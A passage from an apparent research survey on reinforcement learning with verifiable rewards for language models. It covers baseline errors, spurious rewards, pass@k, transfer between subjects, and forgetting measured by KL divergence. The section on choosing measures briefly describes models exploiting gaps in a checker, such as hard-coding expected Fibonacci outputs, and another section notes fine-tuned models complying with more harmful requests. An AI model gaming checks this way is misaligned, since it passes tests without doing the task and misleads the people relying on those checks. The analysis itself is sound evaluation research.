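The size of a gain also depends on the baseline score. Three groups tested Qwen2.5-7B, before any reinforcement learning, on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.6%, Zhou measured 34.5%, and Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured 17.7%. After ordinary GRPO training, Zhou's model scored 74.1%, about 40 points above Zhou's baseline but only about 10 above Hochlehnert's. Ordinary training raised Cai and colleagues' model from 17.7% to 24.0%, still far below the 64.6% that the untrained model scored in Hochlehnert's test.

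Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, found the same problem in most of seven widely shared papers. They compared the score each paper reported for its model before training with the score in the model's official release or in *A Sober Look*, which Prabhu also worked on. In several cases the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when tested correctly.

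Baseline scores are often low because of formatting. An untrained model may find the right answer but not put it in the box that the marking program checks, run into the length limit, or respond badly to a prompt template meant for chat models. Reinforcement learning can fix these faults quickly, because every answer the program can't read earns zero. The improvement is useful to anyone who relies on that program, but the model hasn't become better at mathematics. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) accepted a correct answer in any box, and this alone raised the untrained model's score on every test they used. They attribute part of the gain from short training runs to the model presenting its answers better.

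An evaluator can estimate this part by tuning the prompt and length limit as carefully for the starting model as for the trained one, or by training a control model on a reward for format alone. The developer's own fine-tuned version is also a useful baseline. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, from 64.3% to as much as 79.4% on MATH-500, while the version fine-tuned by its developer, Alibaba, scored 82.9%.

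### Rewards that carry no information

Training with a useless reward as a control can show how much of a gain has nothing to do with the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five different rewards and kept everything else the same. One rewarded correct answers. Another rewarded agreement with the model's own most common answer, right or wrong. The incorrect-label reward used only problems on which the most common answer was wrong, and rewarded only that wrong answer. The format reward was given for writing anything in the answer box, and the random reward gave each answer 1 or 0 by coin toss.

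| Reward | Reported gain on MATH-500 | Score after training | Gain over a 64.3% baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | +29.1 | 78.5% | +14.2 |
| Most common answer | +27.1 | 76.5% | +12.2 |
| Incorrect labels | +24.1 | 73.5% | +9.2 |
| Random | +21.4 | 70.8% | +6.5 |
| Format only | +13.8 | 63.2% | −1.1 |

The last column replaces Shao and colleagues' starting score of 49.4% with the 64.3% that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured for the same model, which is close to Chen and colleagues' 64.5%. The correction is rough, because the scores after training still come from Shao and colleagues' set-up, but with it the gain from the format reward disappears and the gain from the random reward shrinks by more than two-thirds. Shao and colleagues themselves reported that the model was very sensitive to prompts. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same team describes an irrelevant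 prompt that raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points, nearly as much as 300 steps of training on coin tosses.

The gap between correct and random rewards is 7.7 points with either baseline. For this model, that gap is a better estimate than the 29.1 points in the first row of how much the information in the reward contributed.

Other model families responded differently. OLMo2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only when rewarded for correct answers. Meta's Llama models gained little from the spurious rewards or got worse. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models gained from every reward except, in some cases, the random one. Shao and colleagues also tried two published training methods that use very little supervision, and found the same difference between Qwen and the other families. They advise researchers to test any new reward on several model families, since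 almost anything seems to improve Qwen2.5.

Qwen2.5-Math's use of Python code partly explains the gain from spurious rewards. Before training, the model reasoned in code, which it could not run, in 65% of its MATH-500 answers. Those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training on any of the spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, overall accuracy would be 57.6% with code in 90% of answers and 60.9% with code in all of them. The model trained on random rewards reached 70.8%, so something else must also have improved, possibly formatting.

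Random rewards change the model's behaviour even though good and bad answers are equally likely to be rewarded. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* traces this effect to GRPO's clipping. Suppose the clipping limit is 0.2 and the model gives a token a probability of 90%. The upper limit is then 108%, which no probability can reach, so clipping never stops upward pushes, but it stops downward pushes at 72%. Random pushes in both directions therefore tend to make the token more likely. For a token at 5%, the limits are 6% and 4%, and the pushes roughly cancel. Random rewards thus strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, which helps Qwen2.5-Math, whose tendencies suit mathematics, but does little for models with less useful tendencies. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise concludes that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how concentrated the model's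 probabilities are, and does not use any information in the rewards.

### Problems the model may have seen before

Qwen2.5's pretraining data may also have included the test problems and their answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in this field to such contamination. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that spurious rewards make the model recall memorised answers instead of reasoning, and tests which layers are responsible. In those tests, it counts a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That is a strong assumption, since ordinary learning would produce the same pattern.

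Comparing scores on an old exam and a new one gives more direct evidence. On AIME 2024, Shao and colleagues' random and incorrect-label rewards each added 10.2 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score, while rewarding correct answers added 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose problems were written after the models' training data ended, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues saw a similar contrast in two versions of the same model that other groups had trained on correct answers. The original model scored 20.7% on the 2024 exam and the trained versions scored 28.0% and 30.7%, but on the 2025 exam the original scored 8.7% and the trained versions 8.8% and 7.8%.

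Memorised answers would explain these results, but so would a harder exam, or developers choosing methods by their scores on the 2024 problems. All three possibilities make the older test a poor basis for claiming a gain. *Exploration vs Exploitation* used training problems from outside Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources, but that doesn't guarantee that the model hadn't already seen the test problems. Problems written after the starting model's data cutoff and not used in any training decision give better evidence.

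### More problems, or the same ones more often

A gain that survives these checks can still mean either of two things. The model may solve problems that it could not solve before, or it may solve the same problems more reliably. Researchers try to tell these apart by giving the model many attempts. If a single attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. Averaging over all problems gives

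$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

where *N* is the number of problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

A model that solves one problem 50% of the time and another 5% of the time has a pass@1 of 27.5%. Given 100 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve the first and has a 99.4% chance of solving the second, so its pass@100 is 99.7%. If training changes the two rates to 95% and 0%, pass@1 rises to 47.5% and pass@100 falls to 50%. The trained model is much better with a single attempt but much worse with 100 attempts and a way to pick out a correct one.

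The true rates are unknown, so researchers draw *n* answers to each problem, count the *c* correct ones, and compute the chance that a random selection of *k* includes at least one:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

With one correct answer among 256, for instance, the estimate of pass@16 is 16/256, or about 6%.

At large *k* the measure has two weaknesses. It counts lucky guesses as successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right answer on about 23% of problems. It also can't show that a model is unable to solve a problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. If it then succeeds after training, the problem will look newly solvable even if the model's chance of solving it hasn't changed.

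### Evidence that training narrows the model

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) started the dispute. According to the summary in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu et al., 2025), models trained by RLVR did better with one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them when *k*, the number of attempts, was large. On this view, training shifts probability towards solutions the model could already find and adds no new ones. It can even lose some, which researchers call pass@k inversion.

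Zhou's three training runs show the typical pattern on Omni-MATH:

| Attempts (*k*) | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 10.2% | 22.4% | 39.2% | 57.8% | 69.1% |
| After GRPO (average of three runs) | 25.1% | 36.8% | 49.6% | 60.8% | 68.3% |

The trained model leads by 15 points at one attempt but trails by 0.8 points at 256. That deficit is about the standard deviation between runs, and Zhou found no such reversal on MATH-500. Chen and colleagues measured larger drops in a different Qwen model. On OlympiadBench, another collection of competition problems, a basic policy-gradient method lowered pass@256 from 78.5% to 68.7%.

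These results are puzzling because the ideal KL-penalised policy makes every correct answer more likely, however rare it was. Zhou points out that real training samples only a few attempts at each problem. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no success and give GRPO no learning signal. Meanwhile, updates on other problems keep changing the shared parameters, so the rare solution can disappear before training samples and rewards it.

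The model can also lose variety among its correct answers to a single problem. If it can solve the problem by two methods and uses one more often, training samples and rewards that method more often, so the model comes to use it even more. *Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, October 2026) still treats this as a problem of GRPO and proposes a change to the optimiser to reduce it.

Hochlehnert and colleagues found no consistent loss of diversity, but they tested only up to ten attempts. In Zhou's runs, the curves cross somewhere between 64 and 256 attempts. Even within ten attempts, DeepScaleR's lead over R1-Distill on AIME 2024 shrank from 9.0 points to 0.2.

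### Evidence that training adds something

A model can learn to solve new problems even as the total number it can solve falls. Chen and colleagues tracked the problems that untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B had failed in all 256 attempts through training. Some became solvable, mostly early on, but a larger number of other problems became unsolvable as training continued, so the total fell.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) make the claim for tool-using agents in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*. They argue that the question is different for agents with tools, because some tasks need a chain of steps that no number of shorter attempts can replace. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent must first look up the director and then search for that person. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 200 questions and tested it on 100 that required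 such chains, with 64 attempts at each. The untrained agent solved 77 of the 100 at least once. The trained agent solved 81, gaining five that the untrained agent had never solved and losing one that it had.

A five-to-one split is thin evidence, because a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time if problems changed sides at random. Zhai and colleagues found the same split on 100 questions that needed two independent searches, and pooling the two sets lowers that chance to about 4%. On 100 mathematics problems, which the training did not cover, three changed sides in each direction, which gives an idea of how many do so without any real effect. The trained agent did slightly worse on single attempts at the chained questions, 33.5% against 36.3%, so it showed no gain on the trained metric there.

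The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is stronger. A copy of the model that imitated expert solutions to the same 200 questions solved only 73 of the chained questions. The reinforcement-learning agent solved nine that the copy never did, while the copy solved one that the agent never did. Imitation also made the model far more repetitive. In 64 attempts at a question, the copy used about 15 different search sequences, compared with 40 for the untrained agent and 46 after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always reduce variety.

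Cai and colleagues report the largest gains. Their curriculum first draws 256 answers per problem to find problems the model rarely or never solves. The model then imitates a teacher's written solutions to about 20 of these, trains with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty, and repeats the cycle twice. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, whereas ordinary training lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 cases in which a model had failed a test problem 256 times, 226 became solvable. The remaining totals imply that 38 other cases went from solvable to unsolved.

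It is hard to say how much of this is new mathematical ability, or how much comes from reinforcement learning. The teacher's solutions bring in methods from outside, which ordinary GRPO does not. The low baselines add to the uncertainty. One of the five starting models, an 8-billion-parameter descendant of DeepSeek-R1, was already trained to reason, yet it scored 0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 28.7% for a much smaller model of the same kind. If the test cut off or misread the starting model's answers, the model could already solve some of the "unsolvable" problems.

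### How overtraining can produce both results

Chen and colleagues attribute the conflicting findings to overtraining, their term for continued updates on problems the model already solves in some of its attempts. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its true success rate is probably high enough that at least one of 256 attempts would almost always succeed. (At a rate of exactly 1/8, the chance of 256 failures is about one in a thousand trillion.) Further training on that problem can raise pass@1 but can barely raise pass@256. It also makes the model's answers more uniform, and because parameters are shared across problems, this can erase rare solutions to other problems.

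In their main experiment, the model went through the same 7,500 or so training problems 20 times. Problems that it already solved in at least seven of eight attempts grew from 16% to 64% of the training weight. The averages for two harder tests show the cost:

| | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.5% | 79.7% |
| After 5 passes through the data | 37.3% | 75.2% |
| After 20 passes | 37.7% | 70.6% |

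Nearly all the gain in single-attempt accuracy came in the first five passes. The other fifteen added 0.4 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.6 points.

Both sides of the dispute can therefore be right about the same training run. Suppose a model can solve 80 of 100 problems within 256 attempts. Early in training, it learns a technique that lets it solve three more. Later, while practising problems it has already mastered, it loses the ability to solve eight that it used to solve occasionally. The total falls from 80 to 75, which supports the view that training narrows the model, even though the trained model can solve three problems that the untrained model could not.

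Chen and colleagues tested the explanation by restricting which problems could change the model. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the untrained model's on the harder tests. Training only on problems with more successes tended to lower it, and the drop grew with the number of successes. They gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 without subtracting the group's average, so that groups of eight failures would still affect the model. This makes the sampled wrong answers less likely and leaves more probability for other answers, including a correct one that the model hasn't yet produced.

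The full method, which concentrates training on such problems, mostly prevents losses. Its pass@256 was within half a point of the untrained model's on three of four tests and 10 points (three problems) higher on the fourth, AIME 2025. Its single-attempt accuracy was somewhat lower than GRPO's. The explanation is plausible but not yet well tested, because all of these results come from one 7-billion-parameter model and one training set.

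Yao and colleagues seem to conclude the opposite, that longer training can widen what a model can do. In their analysis, the expected change to an option's score is proportional to its current probability, so training at first favours good options that are already common and hardly moves rare ones. Once the common options near their maximum probability, an occasional sample of a better but rarer option can start to shift probability towards it. This happens only if the rare option gets a higher reward than the common one. On a problem that the model already solves, a different correct solution gets the same reward of 1, so longer training does not favour it. Longer training should therefore help only while it includes problems on which the model's usual approach fails.

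Stopping training earlier is the simplest remedy. In a single run, Zhou stopped at step 300 instead of 1,000 and got the same pass@1 (25.0%) and a higher pass@256 (70.2% instead of 68.4%). A developer who tracks only the training reward would not see when to stop. In Chen and colleagues' run, success on the training problems kept climbing, from 69% to 77%, after accuracy on held-out problems had levelled off.

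### Which measure suits which use

For a chatbot that gives each user one answer, the right measure is pass@1, averaged over repeated runs on fresh problems. A drop in pass@256 makes little difference to its users.

Pass@k matters when a system makes many attempts and has a reliable way to recognise a correct one, such as a proof checker. *k* should be the number of attempts the system will make. With Zhou's models, a system that draws 16 answers should use the trained one, which leads by 10 points. If the checker has gaps, pass@k should count only answers that pass a stricter check, because enough attempts will eventually produce one that exploits a gap, such as a program that stores the expected Fibonacci values.

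Without a checker, many systems take the most common answer. Their measure should be the accuracy of that majority vote, since pass@k also counts correct answers that they cannot identify. The problem with a 5% solve rate counts as solved at pass@100, but a majority vote will probably get it wrong. If every attempt has consequences, as when an agent sends payments, the relevant number is the chance that all *k* attempts succeed, which is $p^k$ for a task with success rate *p*. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time completes ten such tasks without a failure only 60% of the time.

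A claim that training added new ability needs a list of the problems gained and lost at large *k*, with the same prompts and marking for both models. Someone should read the reasoning behind the new successes to rule out lucky guesses. A second full set of answers from the untrained model also helps, because the number of problems solved in the second set but not the first shows how many gains to expect by chance.

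Pass@k is also useful when the model will go through another round of reinforcement learning, because the next round cannot reinforce a rare solution that the first round eliminated.

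## Testing skills the reward did not cover

Training on one subject can teach a model habits that help in others, such as checking each step, but it can also damage existing skills. Two large studies measured how gains spread between subjects. One favours reinforcement learning because its gains spread better than those from imitation, while the other emphasises that gains from reinforcement learning often don't spread at all.

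### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 published reasoning models on four mathematics tests, four tests of other reasoning (programming, science, planning and medical questions) and four tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation. Models trained by reinforcement learning consistently carried more of their gains over to the other two groups of tests, while models trained by supervised fine-tuning often got worse at the tasks that need little reasoning. Because the models also differed in size, data and much else, the researchers then ran a controlled comparison.

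The experiment used copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a model that had not yet learnt to follow instructions, and about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy was trained to imitate a larger model's written reasoning, using only solutions that ended in the right answer. Another was trained with GRPO, with rewards for correct answers. The table gives the average score for each group of four tests.

| | Starting model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
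|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Little reasoning | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

(The published table prints 60.0 where this one has 51.0, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

To summarise such results, Huan and colleagues define a Transferability Index:

$$\text{TI} = \frac{\text{average relative gain on the other group}}{\text{average relative gain on mathematics}} \times 100\%$$

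The relative gain on a test is the change in score divided by the starting score. The reinforcement-learning model has an index of 80% for other reasoning tasks and 29% for tasks that need little reasoning, compared with 69% and −41% for the imitating model.

Dividing by the starting score makes the index very sensitive to tests on which the starting model did badly. On ACPBench, a planning test, reinforcement learning raised the score from 10.7% to 65.4%, a relative gain of 511%. On GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, it raised the score from 42.6% to 57.7%, a relative gain of 35%. Without ACPBench, the index for other reasoning would be about 15%. Without CoQA, a conversational test on which the starting model scored 10%, the index for the last group would fall from 29% to about 5%. The reinforcement-learning model scored higher than the starting model on all eight tests outside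 mathematics, but most of the index in each group comes from one test with a low starting score.

Some of the imitating model's losses also look like formatting failures. It scored 2.3% on HaluEval, which asks whether a text contains invented claims. The answer is yes or no, so guessing would score about 50%. Most of the model's answers were probably in a form that the marking program couldn't read. That is a real problem for anyone who relies on the program, but it doesn't mean the model can no longer recognise invented claims.

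### Open models against their starting points

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used 16 benchmarks to compare 18 open models with the models they were made from. The benchmarks tested mathematics, programming and "knowledge-intensive reasoning", which covers medicine, law, finance and checking facts against tables. On average, reinforcement learning raised scores by 2.9 points in the domains a model had trained on and lowered them by 3.2 points elsewhere.

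A few extreme models strongly affect these averages. Three of the 18 lost more than 20 points outside their training domains, and one gained 24. The median model showed a similar but smaller pattern, gaining 1.7 points in its own domains and losing 2.5 elsewhere. Eight of the 18 had no gain to transfer because they did not improve even in their own domains.

The largest changes in score are the hardest to believe. After two models from the same series were trained on code with the same method, the version with 7 billion parameters lost 23 points outside code, while the version with 14 billion gained 24. A finance model fell from 3.3% to 1.3% on PubMedQA, whose questions have three possible answers, so both scores are far below what guessing would achieve. As with HaluEval, the marking program probably failed to find most of the answers.

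The controlled part of the study avoids some of these problems. Hu and colleagues trained three copies of R1-Distill, the 1.5-billion-parameter model that Hochlehnert and colleagues retested, on 40,000 problems each. One copy trained on mathematics, one on code and one on knowledge-intensive questions. The mathematics model gained 3.1 points on mathematics, but its average on everything else fell by 1.8. It got better at code and clearly worse at knowledge-intensive questions, where the code model also got worse. Hu and colleagues conclude that gains spread between subjects with similar patterns of reasoning. Mathematics and code both use fixed logical steps, whereas a legal question may require weighing conflicting evidence.

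The model trained on knowledge-intensive questions fits this account less well, because it got worse in its own domain and better at mathematics. Hu and colleagues suggest that this happened because loosely structured reasoning includes structured reasoning. A simpler possibility is that the gain in mathematics had little to do with what the medical or legal questions teach. Shao and colleagues found that some Qwen models improve at mathematics even when rewards are random, and R1-Distill is built on a Qwen model.

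Changing the starting model to Llama-3.2-3B affected the results more than changing the algorithm, which made little difference. With that model, training on mathematics added 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere, and both gains were statistically significant. The gap between the two gains was about five points in every version of the experiment.

### Why the two studies sound so different

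Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Huan and colleagues mainly compare reinforcement learning with imitation, while Hu and colleagues compare it with no further training. A model that gains three points in mathematics and loses two in law has done badly compared with its starting point, but well compared with a model trained by imitation that lost 25.

The starting models also differ. Qwen3-14B-Base had never learnt to give answers in a requested form, so practice at producing readable answers could raise its scores in every subject. R1-Distill had already learnt how to reason from another model's examples and had less to gain from such practice.

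The subjects tested also differ in how closely they resemble mathematics. Huan and colleagues' "other reasoning" includes programming and science, where Hu and colleagues would also expect a gain. The two groups' categories least like mathematics are also different, since following an instruction to put a title in brackets has little in common with interpreting a contract.

Finally, the scoring differs. Huan and colleagues give every benchmark equal weight and divide by the starting score. Hu and colleagues pool all answers and measure the change in percentage points:

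$$\Delta = \frac{\sum_t N_t R_t\,(A_t^{\text{after}} - A_t^{\text{before}})}{\sum_t N_t R_t}$$

Here $N_t$ is the number of problems in benchmark $t$, $R_t$ is the number of times the model attempted each one, and $A_t$ is its accuracy. A rise from 10% to 28% counts as 18 points, the same as a rise from 60% to 78%. But benchmarks with more problems or more attempts per problem get more weight. The 30 problems of AIME 2024, attempted 16 times each, count for nearly as much as the 500 problems of MATH-500. The scores for each benchmark, in points, are more informative than either summary.

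### Does imitation only memorise?

The title of a 2025 paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, became the slogan of the wider debate (SFT is supervised fine-tuning). In it, Chu and colleagues tested whether a skill still works when the rules or the visual input change. In a card game, for example, a king might count as 10 in training and 13 in the test. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the supervised models in Chu's study got steadily worse under changed conditions in both the card game and a navigation task.

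A later paper, *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025), attributes much of this to training the supervised models on fixed prompts. A model trained on the same instructions in every example does not learn to use them, so it fails to follow a new rule. When Lin and colleagues varied the instructions and included written reasoning in the examples, supervised training matched or beat reinforcement learning on their tests.

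The length of training also matters. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 long mathematics solutions written by a larger model. After one pass through the data, they saw the same pattern as Huan and colleagues, with much better mathematics, little improvement in other reasoning, and worse instruction following. They then continued for eight passes. Scores on several other subjects fell at first, recovered, and ended above the starting model's.

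Both groups used the same starting model and several of the same tests, so their results are roughly comparable. The table shows changes from each group's own starting score, in percentage points.

| | Imitation (Huan) | Reinforcement learning (Huan) | Imitation, eight passes (Ren) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | +13.3 | +15.1 | +19.2 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | −7.8 | +10.9 | +17.6 |
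| Following instructions (IFEval) | −26.9 | +0.8 | +4.7 |
| Recognising invented claims (HaluEval) | −33.4 | +5.0 | +18.1 |

The training problems and test settings differed, so the last two columns can't establish which method is better. But they show that imitating mathematics solutions need not damage other skills. The benefit seems to have come from repeating examples. With the number of updates fixed, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on GPQA, compared with 46.8% for one pass over 20,000.

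The form of the examples mattered more than their content. Ren and colleagues also trained the model on long solutions to Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The model's score on GPQA's science questions rose from 44.1% to 53.0%, although the puzzle involves no science. They attribute this to procedures in the long solutions, such as backtracking and checking. Training on ordinary mathematics solutions without such reasoning lowered most scores. Weaker models copied the length of the long solutions but gained little. Ren and colleagues also found that the trained models complied with more harmful requests, which reasoning tests would not have measured.

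Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, question whether earlier comparisons gave supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning the same amount of data. Supervised fine-tuning typically uses one correct solution per problem, while reinforcement learning generates eight attempts. Hou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other tasks. With one solution per problem, supervised fine-tuning generalized less well to those tasks than reinforcement learning. Using as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had found, about 39,000, nearly closed the gap, and adding 98,000 wrong attempts to match the total number generated by reinforcement learning closed it. They suggest that wrong attempts still contain useful intermediate steps, and that larger datasets include more rare solution methods.

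The best supervised model did better than reinforcement learning, but 90% of its examples came from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning. The result therefore doesn't show that a developer can skip that stage. Reinforcement learning raised the average on the twelve tasks by 10 points, but about 8 of those points came from three tasks. One of the three is MMLU-Pro, where questions have up to ten options and guessing scores about 10%. The starting model scored 9.2% and several supervised models scored under 4%, so much of the apparent difference in reasoning probably comes from how often the models gave readable answers.

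The slogan is too strong. Imitation spreads poorly when the examples are few, uniform or short, or when training stops early.

### Training on the model's own answers

Three features of reinforcement learning could explain why it does less damage under ordinary conditions: it trains on answers the model currently generates, it gets a negative signal from wrong answers, and it applies a KL penalty. Experiments that change one of these at a time suggest that training on the model's current answers is responsible.

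Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained models on one task and measured the average change on others, including mathematics and safety tests. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points, with the change on the trained task first and the average change on the others second:

| Trained task | Imitation | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | +25.2 / −27.8 | +17.8 / −7.7 | +18.4 / −3.4 |
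| General knowledge | +11.1 / −38.5 | +8.6 / +0.1 | +14.6 / +0.2 |
| Countdown puzzles | +25.5 / −36.4 | +7.5 / +0.8 | +60.4 / +0.5 |

REINFORCE, the oldest policy-gradient method, here weights each answer by its unadjusted reward of 1 or 0, so wrong answers contribute nothing. The update is the same as supervised training on correct answers, except that the model writes those answers itself during training. Models learnt less with REINFORCE than with GRPO, but on two of the three tasks they forgot similarly little. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO also made little difference, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions.

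Forgetting also depends on how recently the training answers were generated. A supervised model trained on correct answers generated by its own starting version still forgot a great deal. When Chen, Razin and colleagues generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, most of the forgetting disappeared.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) reached the same conclusion in *RL's Razor* with a different comparison. They trained a model on science questions in four ways, varying whether it learned from its own current answers (on-policy training) and whether it learned from negative examples. Both on-policy methods preserved old skills better, and negative examples made little difference. The 2026 conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* also identifies on-policy training as the key to transfer, whether the training signal is a reward or a supervised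 target. The reward still affects how much the model learns, as GRPO's 60-point gain on Countdown shows.

### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues also explain why on-policy training should cause less forgetting. Many policies can solve a task equally well, and they argue that reinforcement learning tends towards the one closest in KL divergence to the starting model. They call this principle RL's Razor.

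Suppose a model solves the Fibonacci problem with a loop 40% of the time and with recursion 10% of the time, and fails the other 50%. On-policy training that rewards passing programs doubles the probability of both correct methods, so the model ends up using loops 80% of the time and recursion 20%. The KL divergence of the new policy from the old is ln 2, or 0.69, the smallest of any policy that always passes. If the model instead learns to imitate a teacher whose examples all use recursion, it ends up using recursion 100% of the time, and the divergence is ln 10, or 2.30. Both models pass every test, but the second has moved much further from the original. Shenfeld and colleagues prove the general result for rewards of 0 or 1 and a simplified class of policies that real networks do not fit exactly.

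They then tested whether distance predicts forgetting. In their main experiments, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, without a KL penalty, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. They used dozens of runs with different settings to find each method's best available trade-off between learning the new task and keeping old skills. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task with almost no loss of old skills, whereas with imitation the model lost more of them as it learnt more of the new task.

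In a small image-recognition experiment, a network learnt to classify pictures of clothes and to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, and then trained further on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number, so many different sets of answers were correct. KL divergence on the digits accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes, while the size of the change in its parameters accounted for at most 58%. Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which correct labels were closest to the network's existing answers. Supervised learning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the Fibonacci example, this would mean giving the model 80% loops and 20% recursion to imitate.

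In the language models, the same kind of curve explained 71% of the variation. If the relationship held generally, a developer could estimate the damage to every old skill from the training prompts alone.

### Where the relationship breaks down

Other measurements suggest that forgetting tends to increase with KL divergence, but not consistently. In Chen, Razin and colleagues' experiments, the correlation between the two was 0.52, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation. This is partly because the same KL divergence can go with different amounts of forgetting on different tasks. When their 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learnt Countdown through GRPO, the KL divergence was 34.9 and the model lost 0.9 points on other tasks. When the same model learnt to imitate its own earlier answers to general-knowledge questions, the KL divergence was only 3.0, but it lost 14.0 points.

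Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) measured helpfulness and safety most directly, in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*. They trained models of several sizes to behave safely, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics with settings that ranged from gentle to aggressive. Safety and helpfulness scores both fell as the KL divergence between the old and new models grew, and helpfulness nearly collapsed at about 0.3 per token. Developers can't treat that figure as a safe limit for reinforcement learning, because the drift came from supervised fine-tuning. Sabbaghi and colleagues also measured KL in the opposite direction from Shenfeld and colleagues, averaging over the new model's outputs instead of the old one's.

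In the same experiments, forgetting depended partly on distance, but also on the model's size and how firmly it had learnt the skill in the first place. Larger models lost less at a given KL. So did models whose safety training had used a variant of GRPO that gives extra weight to low-scoring answers, which favours behaviour that survives small changes. The variant also helped models retain mathematical skill. One model trained with GRPO and another trained with the variant both scored 73.0% on MATH-500. After identical fine-tuning on code, they were equally good at programming, but the GRPO model's MATH-500 score had dropped to 42.3% and the other's to 64.5%.

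*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) searches for the missing factor in the internal circuits of the same 3-billion-parameter model that Shenfeld and colleagues used. It finds that reinforcement learning preserves more of the circuits behind old skills and learns the new task more slowly.

A more basic difficulty is that old tasks have different prompts from the new one. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that KL divergence on an old task's own inputs limits the loss on that task, and argues that KL on the new task gives protection only if the two kinds of input are similar. A standard inequality shows how such a limit works. For a reward between 0 and 1,

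$$\text{loss on the old task} \;\leq\; \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$$

where the divergence covers whole answers to the old task's prompts. A divergence of 0.02 guarantees a loss of at most 10 points. Like the bound in *Correlated Proxies*, though, this one is useless for long answers: 0.02 per token adds up to 4 over 200 tokens.

Drift on old prompts is informative even without a guarantee. Huan and colleagues measured it for a second imitating model, trained to copy short solutions. Its KL divergence was 0.37 on mathematics and 0.28 on instruction-following prompts, where its score fell by 28 points. The reinforcement-learning model's divergence was 0.08 on mathematics and only 0.02 on the instruction-following prompts, where its score hardly changed.

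Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting. In a simulation by Chen, Razin and colleagues, it began to do so when the new task was far from anything the starting model did. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) cautions that this kind of simulation favours reinforcement learning, because the supervised version fits only new data while the reinforcement-learning version fits a mixture that includes old behaviour. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2026) treats the loss of general abilities as a practical problem in RLVR for models that read images, and counters it by mixing earlier material into training. Robot-control models seem less prone to forgetting under reinforcement learning. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports little forgetting when they learn tasks one after another this way, but heavy forgetting when they learn by imitation instead.

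### Choosing tasks at graded distances

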